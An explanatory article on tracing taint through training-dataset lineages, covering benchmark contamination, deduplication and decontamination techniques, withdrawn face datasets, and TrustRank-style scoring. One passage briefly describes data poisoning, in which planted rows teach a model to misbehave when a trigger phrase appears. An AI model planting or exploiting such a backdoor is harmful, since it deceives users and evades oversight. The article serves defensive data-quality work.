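# Scoring training datasets by their distance from contaminated sources

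## What makes a training dataset tainted, and what is a provenance graph?

A training dataset is a collection of examples that a machine-learning model learns from. A language model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of general text, most of it from the web. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective collection, usually questions paired with good answers.

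Developers rarely write a fine-tuning dataset from scratch. They copy, reword, filter and mix datasets that others have published, most of which were made the same way. A fault in an early dataset can therefore turn up in a later one whose developers never opened the original. Taint is the unwanted content or influence that a dataset inherits this way.

A dataset could be scored for taint based on the number of derivation steps between it and a source known to be bad. This idea borrows from web search and financial investigation. TrustRank, an algorithm for telling useful web pages from spam, spreads trust along links from a few pages that people have checked. Investigators similarly follow stolen cryptocurrency from one payment to the next.

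### How developers build a fine-tuning dataset

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo language models along with their training data, so it is unusually easy to see how the data was put together. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci Think SFT, a fine-tuning set of about 2.27 million examples that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. The developers started with questions from other people's datasets. About a third of the examples use mathematics questions from one of these, OpenThoughts3, which repeats each question up to sixteen times with different answers.

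When a question lacked a complete worked answer, the developers had another model write one. They used QwQ-32B for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety. A model that writes training data is called a teacher, and the model trained on that data is called its student.

The developers then filtered out examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, and ran small experiments to decide how much of each category to mix in. Last, they removed examples that matched questions in the benchmarks they planned to use on the finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, and removing its questions from training data is called decontamination. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on a newer model for mathematics and search, describes much the same pipeline. That model's developers discarded about half of their candidate examples during filtering.

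*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "dataset" for any collection of single examples, raw sources or other datasets. The paper examined about 1.45 million training problems with checkable answers, taken from many published datasets, and traced more than 99% of them to 20 original sources, such as a website or a competition. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that compares fine-tuning datasets, also found that most new datasets repurpose old ones and that data made from scratch is scarce. Because so many datasets draw on the same few sources, a fault in one source can spread to many of them.

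### Four kinds of taint

Researchers have paid most attention to leaked test questions, a problem usually called benchmark contamination. If a benchmark's questions get into training data, a model can score well by remembering them, and the score no longer measures how well the model handles new problems. Huang and colleagues compared their training problems with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items. Many differed from the test question only in formatting, and some were lightly reworded. The count includes only pairs that were at least 90% similar. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers still saw substantial leakage at around 80%, particularly among converted multiple-choice questions. Most benchmarks are public, so researchers have a list to check training data against.

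No such list exists for poisoned examples, which someone plants on purpose. An attacker who can edit a public dataset might add a few hundred ordinary-looking rows that teach a model to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. These rows may be harder to filter out than test questions that slipped in by accident, because the attacker has every reason to make them survive filtering.

A flawed teacher is a third source of taint, because a student can pick up its habits along with its answers. The Olmo developers evidently worried about this. *Olmo 3* lists filters for mentions of other model developers and for reasoning that reflected Chinese political values (both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 come from Chinese companies). Before training the larger model, the developers also removed answers in which the model identified itself as something other than Olmo. Filters can catch these traits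 because they appear in the text. Filtering is much harder in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that does not mention it.

Finally, some material is tainted because it is illegal or its creators have withdrawn it. Outside researchers found racist and misogynistic labels and non-consensual pornography in Tiny Images, a collection of very small pictures for teaching computers to recognise objects. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that the dataset's creators withdrew all of it, saying that nobody could find every bad item. The quantity of such material matters little, because an illegal image is still illegal among ten million others. A poisoned example, by contrast, might lose some of its effect when enough clean data surrounds it.

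### The provenance graph

A provenance graph shows how datasets and models derive from one another. Each node is a dataset or a model that generates data, and each edge points from a source to something made from it. One edge is one hop. A flagged source is a dataset, benchmark or model known to contain something that should not enter training.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed several hundred such links from dataset documentation, and four of its datasets make a small example. Omni-MATH, a benchmark of more than 4,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, has arrows to two training datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which both took problems directly from it. Each of those has an arrow to a fourth dataset, Caco-1.3M. Omni-MATH is the flagged source only because its questions do not belong in training data, and nothing is wrong with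 it as a test. DeepScaleR and Big-Math are one hop away from it, and Caco-1.3M is two hops away through either of them. The makers of Caco-1.3M did not add Omni-MATH directly, but their dataset inherited many of its questions.

The distance between two datasets in such a graph can depend on the route. Li and colleagues found that SYNTHETIC-2, another reasoning dataset, is two hops from Omni-MATH by one route and three by another, because one of its parents drew on both Omni-MATH and DeepScaleR.

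SYNTHETIC-2 is also a source for the Olmo fine-tuning set, so that set is three hops below Omni-MATH by the shorter route. The Olmo developers decontaminated their data against their own tests, but the list of chat benchmarks in *Olmo 3* does not include Omni-MATH, so checking the data against that list would not involve searching for Omni-MATH questions. Neither paper reports how many of those questions, if any, reached the fine-tuning set.

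The nodes in Li and colleagues' graph are all datasets, but tracing a teacher's traits requires nodes for models too. An arrow would then run from QwQ-32B to the Olmo fine-tuning set, and another from that set to the Olmo 3 models. A student can also become a teacher. For example, the developers had Olmo 2, the previous generation, write exercises about long scientific documents for another part of Olmo 3's training data.

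### Five kinds of derivation

An arrow alone does not show what passed along it. Li and colleagues therefore label each one with one of five kinds of derivation.

The simplest is direct inclusion, in which the maker copies all or part of a dataset unchanged, along with any taint in the copied rows.

Rewording, which Li and colleagues call semantic evolution, alters or enhances a question and lets its meaning shift a little. In a similar change, multiple-choice questions from an older dataset, NuminaMath-CoT, became open-ended questions in Eurus-2-RL-Data. Huang and colleagues found that many later datasets inherited the converted versions. A leaked test question can keep its substance through such a change but lose its original wording, so a check that compares words can miss it.

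In chain-of-thought distillation, a stronger model writes a new answer with long step-by-step reasoning, but the question stays the same. Any leaked question therefore remains in the dataset. Replacing the old answer removes any visible faults of whoever wrote it but introduces the stronger model's habits, so distillation can remove one taint and add another.

In synthetic generation, a model writes new questions and answers using old examples as seeds. *MindLoom* (2026), which describes a way of synthesising hard reasoning problems, relies on a reference bank of 58,526 problems from 16 datasets. Several of the 16 are well-known benchmarks, including the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. A problem generated from such a seed need not share a sentence with it. The new problem might still make the test easier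 for a student, and comparing the wording would not show whether it does.

The last kind is fusion, where the maker combines material from several sources into single problems. For instance, the answer to one question might become a number in the next, so that a leaked test question makes up only half of a training example.

These labels are only as accurate as the datasets' documentation. Some dataset pages describe the data only as "based on" something else. Li and colleagues' tracing software then infers the method from context or defaults to direct inclusion, so an edge labeled as direct inclusion may involve some rewriting.

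### Why deleting a source does not reach its descendants

Deleting a bad source does not delete the datasets derived from it, because each is a separate file, usually on someone else's server.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) documented how this went for two collections of pictures of people. MS-Celeb-1M was a face recognition dataset from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC came from video that researchers recorded on the Duke University campus. Their creators withdrew both in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. The study also covered a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which its creators had not withdrawn. It reviewed 946 papers that cited the three datasets or their derivatives, and examined 41 derivatives, counting trained models as well as datasets.

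After MS-Celeb-1M was taken down, copies of the original remained on Academic Torrents and Archive.org, five derived datasets still offered its images, and 20 code repositories still offered models trained on it. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still carried its images, which was enough to keep the data in use. In a 20% sample of the literature, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers from 2020, compared with 54 for MS-Celeb-1M. A separate post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reports that at least 135 papers used the Duke data after the takedown.

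Five of the derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M were cleaned versions, whose makers had removed wrong or noisy images. This made the dataset more accurate but did nothing about consent. The licence of MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found with models trained on it, only three carried the same restriction. The researchers also kept finding derivatives that were missing from their own list. They knew of no systematic way to find them all, and they present their counts as lower bounds.

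*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in earlier work. That count came from a web search for the dataset's name together with the word "GitHub". The search would miss projects that used a derivative under another name, and much of the dataset's continued use had taken that form. The number of projects may well have fallen, but probably not by that much.

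### A score that shrinks with distance

A provenance graph can be used to list the descendants of a bad source. Where 20 sources feed almost everything, that list will often be too long to act on, and it doesn't distinguish near-copies from distant descendants. A score can rank the descendants by their distance from the source. The simplest version gives the flagged source a value of 1 and multiplies by a decay factor, a fixed number below 1, at each hop. With a factor of 0.5, DeepScaleR and Big-Math would each get 0.5, and Caco-1.3M would get 0.25 along each of its two routes. The method would also need a rule for whether to add those two values.

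Scoring datasets by their distance from a contaminated source might work because makers tend to select, reword and dilute data at every step, so less of the original fault should remain after three steps than after one. The score could still mislead, since steps don't necessarily remove the same share of the fault. For example, one maker might copy every row while another replaces every word.

Testing the score also requires a definition of how tainted a dataset is. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a training dataset of a million rows contains 500 of them. Benchmark coverage, the share of the benchmark's questions found in the dataset, is 50%. Corpus share, the share of the dataset's rows that are tainted, is 0.05%. A small dataset with 50 of the questions would have only 5% coverage but could have a far higher corpus share, so the two measures can rank datasets in opposite orders.

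The alternative is to compare texts. Developers already do this through deduplication, which removes repeated items but keeps one copy, and decontamination, which removes items that match a forbidden list. Li and colleagues argue that derivation links are more robust because they still connect a dataset to its origins after heavy editing has removed any resemblance. That is true, but a link shows only that one dataset drew on another. A useful score would have to identify tainted datasets that text comparison misses, without flagging many untainted ones.

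No published study appears to have run TrustRank on a graph of datasets, so the evidence has to come from contamination that researchers have measured along real lineages and from traits they have followed down chains of models. That evidence has to show whether a score that shrinks with each hop ranks datasets by how tainted they are, and whether it detects taint that comparing texts does not.

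## What does deduplication catch, and what does it miss?

Deduplication compares a corpus only with itself, while decontamination compares it with an outside list of items to exclude.

Developers deduplicate mainly to save computing time and to stop models from reproducing their training data, because a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplicating model input, describes a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Deduplication removes repeated text whether or not it is harmful.

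Deduplication leaves one copy of each leaked test question, whether the question occurred once or sixteen times. Benchmark coverage doesn't fall, because every leaked question is still in the dataset. Corpus share can even rise. Suppose a dataset of a million rows contains 500 leaked questions, each occurring once, and half of the rows are surplus copies of ordinary text. Deduplication shrinks the dataset to 500,000 rows and doubles the corpus share of leaked questions from 0.05% to 0.1%. A poisoned row or illegal image that occurs only once also stays in the dataset.

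Both procedures need a rule for deciding when two items match, and developers use much the same methods for both.

### How the matching works

The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and different texts almost never do, so a computer can look up each code in a table instead of comparing every pair of texts.

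Huang and colleagues began tracing the origins of their training problems by giving each one a 40-character code computed from its text. They went through the datasets in order of release, so the first dataset with a given code was where that problem had first appeared. Changing one character produces a completely different code, so before computing the codes they had to remove each dataset's own formatting and added instructions, after inspecting 30 to 50 examples from each by hand.

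Hashing whole items misses a passage that two otherwise different documents share. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes how developers handle this. Lee and colleagues built a suffix array, an alphabetical index of the text starting from every position in the corpus, to put repeated passages next to each other, then removed repeats of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). The developers of Dolma, a pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute, checked documents and paragraphs for repeats with a Bloom filter, a compact record of what has already occurred.

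MinHash finds texts that are nearly the same. It treats each text as a set of overlapping word sequences, or n-grams, where n is the number of words in each sequence. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, two 100-word texts that differ in one word near the middle share 91 of their 101 distinct five-word sequences, which gives a similarity of 0.90. With 13-word sequences, the similarity falls to 0.74 because the changed word affects more sequences.

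A million texts make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash avoids most of that work. A hash function assigns a number to every n-gram, and the computer keeps only the smallest number for each text. For any two texts, each n-gram in their combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts get the same minimum only if that n-gram occurs in both. The chance that their minimums agree is therefore their Jaccard similarity, written s below. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers.

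The next step, banding, picks out the pairs worth checking. The computer splits each signature into b bands of r numbers, or rows, and two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on every row of at least one band. They agree on a whole band with probability s^r, and they fail on all the bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of detection is what remains:

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 16 bands of 8 rows, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 has a 0.7^8 ≈ 0.058 chance of agreeing on any one band, and about a 0.61 chance of being detected overall. The chance of detection is about 0.001 at a similarity of 0.3 and above 0.999 at 0.9. This setting flags almost no unrelated texts as candidates, but it misses about four in ten pairs at 0.7. Using more bands with fewer rows would catch more of these pairs but produce more false candidates.

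MinHash on whole documents can also miss a short passage copied into a long document. If a 1,000-word web page contains a 50-word test question, the question accounts for 46 of the page's 996 five-word sequences. The similarity between the two is below 0.05, so MinHash would almost certainly miss the copy.

For this reason, decontamination usually relies on n-gram overlap, which checks whether any run of n words from a test question occurs in the training text, however long that text is. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes several variants. Meta's version for Llama 2 allows a few mismatched tokens, and a later one scores a question by its longest matching stretch. Some questions are too short for this kind of check. "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value",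 from a benchmark of Python exercises, has only nine words, so it contains no 13-word run.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by meaning. A language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Huang and colleagues used embeddings for the problems that hashing had left unmatched, and checked the proposed matches by hand. As long as more than 1% of the problems had no known source, they looked for missing datasets and ran the matching again.

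### Rephrased test questions

Word matching fails easily when someone rewords a question. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a strong language model rephrase benchmark questions, and repeated this until an n-gram check no longer found a match. They then fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 on the rephrased questions and tested them on the originals. These are the results for the models with 13 billion parameters:

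| Benchmark | Before | After training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (arithmetic word problems) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Even training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions raised the MMLU score to 80.9%. But these models trained on little besides a reworded test, with 16 passes over it for MMLU, so the gains are much larger than a few leaked test items would produce.

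Yang and colleagues also found rephrased questions in datasets already in use. Between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlapped with samples from large pretraining corpora. CodeAlpaca, a dataset that GPT-3.5 generated, contained rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval. Its makers may well not have known, since a model that has learned a test question can write a version of it without being asked to.

Huang and colleagues counted only items with at least 90% similarity, so the 36,148 leaks they found were mostly close to the original wording. One pair, which scored 0.98, differed only in line breaks and typesetting. Another pair describes a game on a row of nine cells. One version asks for a formula in n for the maximum number of moves, while the other sets n to 40 and adds a genie who grants a wish. Anyone who knows the formula can work out the number. This pair scored 0.9002, so a slightly stricter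 cut-off would have missed it, just as the existing one missed leaks among the converted multiple-choice questions.

It isn't clear how much these leaks raised scores. When Huang and colleagues removed the leaked items from DeepScaleR and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest, its average over seven benchmarks rose from 24.4% to 26.1%. With another dataset, DAPO-Math-17k, the average barely changed. If the models had relied heavily on memorised answers, removing the leaked items should have lowered their scores. However, these models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final answer without showing it a worked solution, so they may have had less to memorise than models trained on written answers.

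### Semantic duplicates

A training problem can also reveal how to solve a test question without rewording it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) calls a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one test question asks for a function that checks whether two lists share an element. A training example asks for a function that returns all the elements two lists share, and anyone who can write the second function can easily write the first.

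The researchers searched data used to train Olmo 3, including a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of three datasets for later training, totaling about 260 gigabytes. They used embeddings to find the training items closest to each test question, then had a language model judge 100 candidates from each of five datasets. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

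Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination procedures on the pairs they had confirmed. The best, GPT-4's 50-character match, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. The Olmo developers' procedure removed 5.8%, and a combination of MinHash and 13-word matching removed 0.09%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

The rates are probably this low in part because the Olmo developers had already filtered some of the easier matches out of their data. Most of the remaining pairs were also far from exact copies. In 63% of a set of CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the underlying algorithm. Plain paraphrases made up 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs.

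These duplicates may not all count as taint. MBPP exercises are so basic that any large collection of code will contain some of them by accident. One duplicate, a Java program that reverses the vowels in a word, is dated 2018, and MBPP came out in 2021. The program can't have come from the benchmark, so a provenance graph would have no path between them, and a score based on hops would miss it too.

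Semantic duplicates can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries built from logical clues. They wrote new stories around the clues for half of the mysteries and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on those stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves, even though the second half had no duplicates in the training data, so the model had evidently got better at this type of puzzle in general. Exact copies raised accuracy about as much, while text that was merely similar made almost no difference. But on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

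In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data than the same models trained on clean data. The researchers chose the amount to match a natural rate of four duplicates per test question in every 10,000 examples, but they estimated that rate from MBPP and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in their search. Benchmarks with more unusual questions probably have fewer duplicates, so the gain in practice may often be smaller.

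The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, even though the developers reported the model's score on that benchmark. Ordinary word matching could have found these copies. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error.

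### Fuzzy duplicates

Removing exact repeats may not even prevent a model from memorising exact wording. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, studied fuzzy duplicates, which are copies with some words changed, missing or out of order. They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted about half of them into a collection of books, each with nine altered copies. They then trained existing language models further on the books and tested whether the models' predictions revealed which passages had been inserted. From this, they worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

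A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, depending on the model. A copy with half of its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Complete paraphrases ranged from 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that kept more of the original's word sequences. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memorization depends mostly on shared wording and only slightly on shared meaning. They tested fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

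Fuzzy duplicates, or near-copies, are common even in carefully cleaned data. SlimPajama is a pretraining corpus whose deduplication removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, cutting the original corpus by about half. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each in SlimPajama and found that each had, on average, around 4,000 more copies within 14 edits. They estimated that removing every repeated run of 50 tokens, a common stricter rule, would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage at a distance of 20 edits. They deliberately chose passages that repeat a lot, such as template articles about French towns, so a typical passage would have far fewer near-copies.

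These results can be reconciled with the MuSR experiment, where rewritten mysteries helped about as much as exact copies. A model can still learn how to solve a mystery from a rewritten version, but the artificial passages contained nothing useful to learn apart from their wording. A paraphrase may therefore raise a model's test score a lot even if it does little to make the model recite private or copyrighted text.

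### Searching by meaning

Automated searches found most of these rewordings, so developers could run the same searches before training. Yang and colleagues proposed this in 2023. Their method uses an embedding search to find the training items closest to each test question, then has a strong language model judge whether any of them is the same question. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a faster kind of search that also matches words with similar meanings. It lists 36 examples of benchmark contamination that only this softer search flagged, with the results of a manual check.

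Few developers report checking for contamination by meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the published decontamination procedures for nine models or model families, and every method the developers named compares wording. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for meaning, and it gives no details.

Cost is one possible reason. Converting the 260 gigabytes of Olmo text into embeddings took about two days on eight powerful AI chips (H100s). Nearly all of that text came from a 1% sample, so the full pretraining corpus would take about 200 days on the same machine. A large developer could spread the work over hundreds of chips, but most people who publish datasets could not. Judging adds to the cost, with up to 500 comparisons for each test question. Checking fewer candidates would save money but miss many duplicates. The closest match was a semantic duplicate for only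 28% of the CodeForces problems, but the judge found at least one duplicate for 76% when it checked the top 100 matches in each dataset.

Embedding similarity also produces false positives. Yang and colleagues point out that embeddings can't reliably distinguish a rephrased history question from other questions about the same period. In the Olmo data, only 60% to 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. Deleting everything above that threshold would remove many non-duplicates and still miss the duplicates below it.

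A language-model judge is more accurate. Spiesberger and colleagues tested theirs on 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It identified at least 96% of the exact and reworded duplicates, and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Because most candidates are not duplicates, even a low error rate can produce many false positives. If 50 of 1,000 candidates were real duplicates, the judge could find 48 of them and wrongly flag another 52, so about half of the flagged pairs would be false positives. The researchers therefore had a stronger model check the flagged pairs. The judge was also less accurate when the test question was a special case of a more general training problem, and missed 30% of such pairs for CodeForces.

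Smaller models may lower the cost. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models to reproduce the judge's labels, and the models caught 84% and 89% of the duplicates in a separate set of pairs, with few false alarms. A developer could probably use such a model to catch most simple rewordings of a known benchmark.

### What each method misses

- Exact hashing misses any copy with even one changed character.
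- MinHash misses many heavily edited copies, as well as short questions inside long documents.
- N-gram overlap misses most rewordings and translations, and any question shorter than the required run of words.
- Embedding similarity misses duplicates that score below the cut-off, which can include translations if the embedding model knows only one language.
- A language-model judge misses whatever the search did not retrieve, and some training problems that include the test question as a special case.
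- Decontamination by any of these methods misses taint that is not on the list, such as questions from a benchmark nobody thought to include, a newly planted poisoned row, or a teacher's trait that passes to a student through faithful paraphrases.

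## How does TrustRank spread trust, and can it spread suspicion?

TrustRank scores a web page using the links that lead to it, not its text. Spammers had learned to fool search engines by filling a page with thousands of popular search terms in invisible type, or by creating many fake pages that all linked to one target. Most people can recognise blatant spam, but no company can pay people to check billions of pages. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a way to extend a small number of human checks to much of the web.

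### Checking a few pages by hand

An expert first examines a small set of pages, called seeds, and marks each one good or bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues extend these judgements to other pages using what they call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People who write useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam.

Good sites do sometimes link to bad ones. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards. They also build "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copied software documentation, but hide links to spam. Spammers often link to good pages, too, to look respectable.

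Each check takes time, so the expert should start with pages that lead to many others, directly or through several links. Gyöngyi and colleagues find these by reversing every link and then running PageRank, an algorithm that rates a page as important if other important pages link to it.

### How trust shrinks with distance

Trust should fall with distance from a good seed, because each further link is another chance to reach a bad page. The simplest method would instead fully trust every page within, say, three links of a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe two ways to reduce trust with distance.

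Dampening multiplies trust by a fixed number β below 1 at each link. A good seed scores 1, a page one link away scores β, and a page two links away scores β². Applying a decay factor at each hop of a provenance graph is the same calculation.

In trust splitting, a page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Each link counts for less on a page with many links because someone who lists three has probably looked at all of them, while someone who lists hundreds may not have. If two good seeds each have a score of 1, and one has two outgoing links and the other has three, a page that both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

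TrustRank combines dampening and splitting in one update:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of all the pages' scores, and α is the decay factor, usually 0.85. T is a table with an entry for each pair of pages. If page q links to page p, the entry is 1 divided by the number of links on q, and otherwise it is 0. In the list d, each good seed has an equal share of 1, and every other page has 0. The computer starts with t equal to d and repeats the update, 20 times in the original experiment.

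The paper works through an example with seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good, and pages 5 to 7 are bad. Page 1 links to 2, page 2 to 3 and 4, page 3 back to 2, page 4 to 5, page 5 to 6 and 7, and page 6 to 3. The expert checks pages 2, 4 and 5, and finds that 2 and 4 are good, so each of those gets 1/2 in d. With α at 0.85, the final scores are:

| Page | Quality | TrustRank score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0 |
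| 2 | good, seed | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 0.12 |
| 4 | good, seed | 0.15 |
| 5 | bad | 0.13 |
| 6 | bad | 0.05 |
| 7 | bad | 0.05 |

Page 4 gets 0.15 × 1/2 = 0.075 for being a seed. It also gets half of page 2's score multiplied by the decay factor, or 0.85 × 0.18/2 ≈ 0.077, for a total of about 0.15. Page 4's only link is the mistaken one to page 5, so page 5 receives 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13.

That puts page 5 above page 3, a good page, even though the expert had already judged page 5 bad. TrustRank uses a bad verdict only to keep a page out of the seed set. Page 1 is good but scores 0 because no page links to it.

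### The AltaVista test

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on every page that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and ranked the sites as possible seeds. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The researchers kept only candidates that appeared in a major directory and examined the top 1,250 by hand. They chose 178 as good seeds, each controlled by an identifiable body such as a university, company or government agency.

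The TrustRank evaluation divided all the sites into 20 buckets by PageRank, with the highest-scoring sites in the first bucket, and sampled 50 sites at random from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. The evaluation then divided the sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes and compared the two rankings.

The top five TrustRank buckets contained almost no spam, while nearly 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second bucket were spam. TrustRank moved the spam sites in that PageRank bucket down by seven buckets on average. Each bucket's percentage is based on a few dozen sites, and the first author judged all the sites himself, but the difference in the top buckets is large.

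TrustRank did less well further down the ranking. Of the sample sites in its first ten buckets, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those buckets held only 55% of the good sites. About 13.2 million sites, or 43% of the total, had no incoming links and all scored 0, so TrustRank could not rank them. Gyöngyi and colleagues didn't consider this serious, because a search engine would rank such sites low anyway.

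The choice of seeds also affects the results. Wu, Goel and Davison (*Topical TrustRank*, 2006) showed that TrustRank favours subjects with many seeds. If many seeds are about sports, a spammer who tricks a few sports sites into linking to a page may get it ranked above good pages on a subject with few seeds. They calculated a separate score for each topic and combined the scores, which reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with ordinary TrustRank.

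None of these experiments measured how much trust should fall with each link. Gyöngyi and colleagues took the value of 0.85 from earlier work on PageRank, so their results don't show that it would suit a dataset graph.

### Starting from bad pages

If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to spam is probably spam itself. Krishnan and Raj (2006), in *Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank*, therefore started from known spam and followed the links backward. The suspicion score a of page p is

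a(p) = α Σ a(q)/in(q) + (1 − α)b(p)

where the sum covers every page q that p links to, in(q) is the number of pages that link to q, and b divides a total of 1 equally among the bad seeds. This is TrustRank with every link reversed and bad seeds in place of good ones.

Krishnan and Raj tested Anti-Trust Rank on about 18.5 million British web pages from 2002. They counted a page as spam if its address contained a string such as "casino" or "viagra", and didn't check the results by hand. By this measure, 0.28% of the pages were spam. With 40 seeds for each method, Anti-Trust Rank found spam with higher precision than TrustRank at every list length they tried. The average PageRank of the spam it found was also more than six times that of the spam TrustRank found, so this spam was more likely to appear in search results. Anti-Trust Rank improved further with 80 or 120 seeds.

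The comparison probably overstates Anti-Trust Rank's advantage. Krishnan and Raj used TrustRank to detect spam by taking the pages with the lowest trust scores. With only 40 good seeds, many ordinary pages must have scored low just because they were far from all of them. A high Anti-Trust Rank score, however, meant that a page's links led to known spam.

Measurements of links support the basic assumption. In *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure*, Gan and Suel (2007) studied about 239,000 Swiss web hosts that an automatic classifier had labelled as spam or not. Among sites with more than five outgoing links, many spam sites linked only to other spam, and almost no good sites did. Incoming links were less informative, since good sites also received some links from spam.

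BadRank is a very similar method that began as speculation on a web page about how Google penalised spam. Kolda and Procopio (2009), in *Generalized BadRank with Graduated Trust*, examined its mathematics and tested 48 versions. They found that it doesn't work well as a spam detector by itself, because it can only find pages connected to the bad seeds, but that it improved a detector that also used other information.

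They also showed that the scores can behave strangely when some pages have no incoming links. Suspicion that reaches such a page cannot spread further, and in one five-page example, all the scores gradually shrank to zero. One possible fix is to make each of these pages link to itself, but in the same example this gave a score of 0.51 to a page two links from the bad seed, while the seed itself scored only 0.19.

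### Combining trust and suspicion

A second paper by Wu, Goel and Davison from 2006, *Propagating Trust and Distrust to Demote Web Spam*, questioned the rules for dividing scores and adding them up. According to *Trust and the Internet Web Search Spam*, a blog post about the paper, they saw no good reason why two equally trusted pages should pass on different amounts just because one has more links. They tried several other rules, which Finin, Kagal and Olmedilla (2006) summarise in *Report on the Models of Trust for the Web Workshop (MTW'06)*. A page could take the sum of what its parents pass on, only the largest share, or a sum capped by its highest-scoring parent. Some of these alternatives demoted spam better than the original rules, according to *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of web spam research.

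Wu and colleagues also combined the two scores by subtracting 0.9 times a page's suspicion from 0.1 times its trust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retested this formula on two large collections in *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam* (2011). On the first, a collection of British sites, the formula moved known spam slightly further down the ranking than any other method. On the second, which contained much more spam, it moved some spam pages up.

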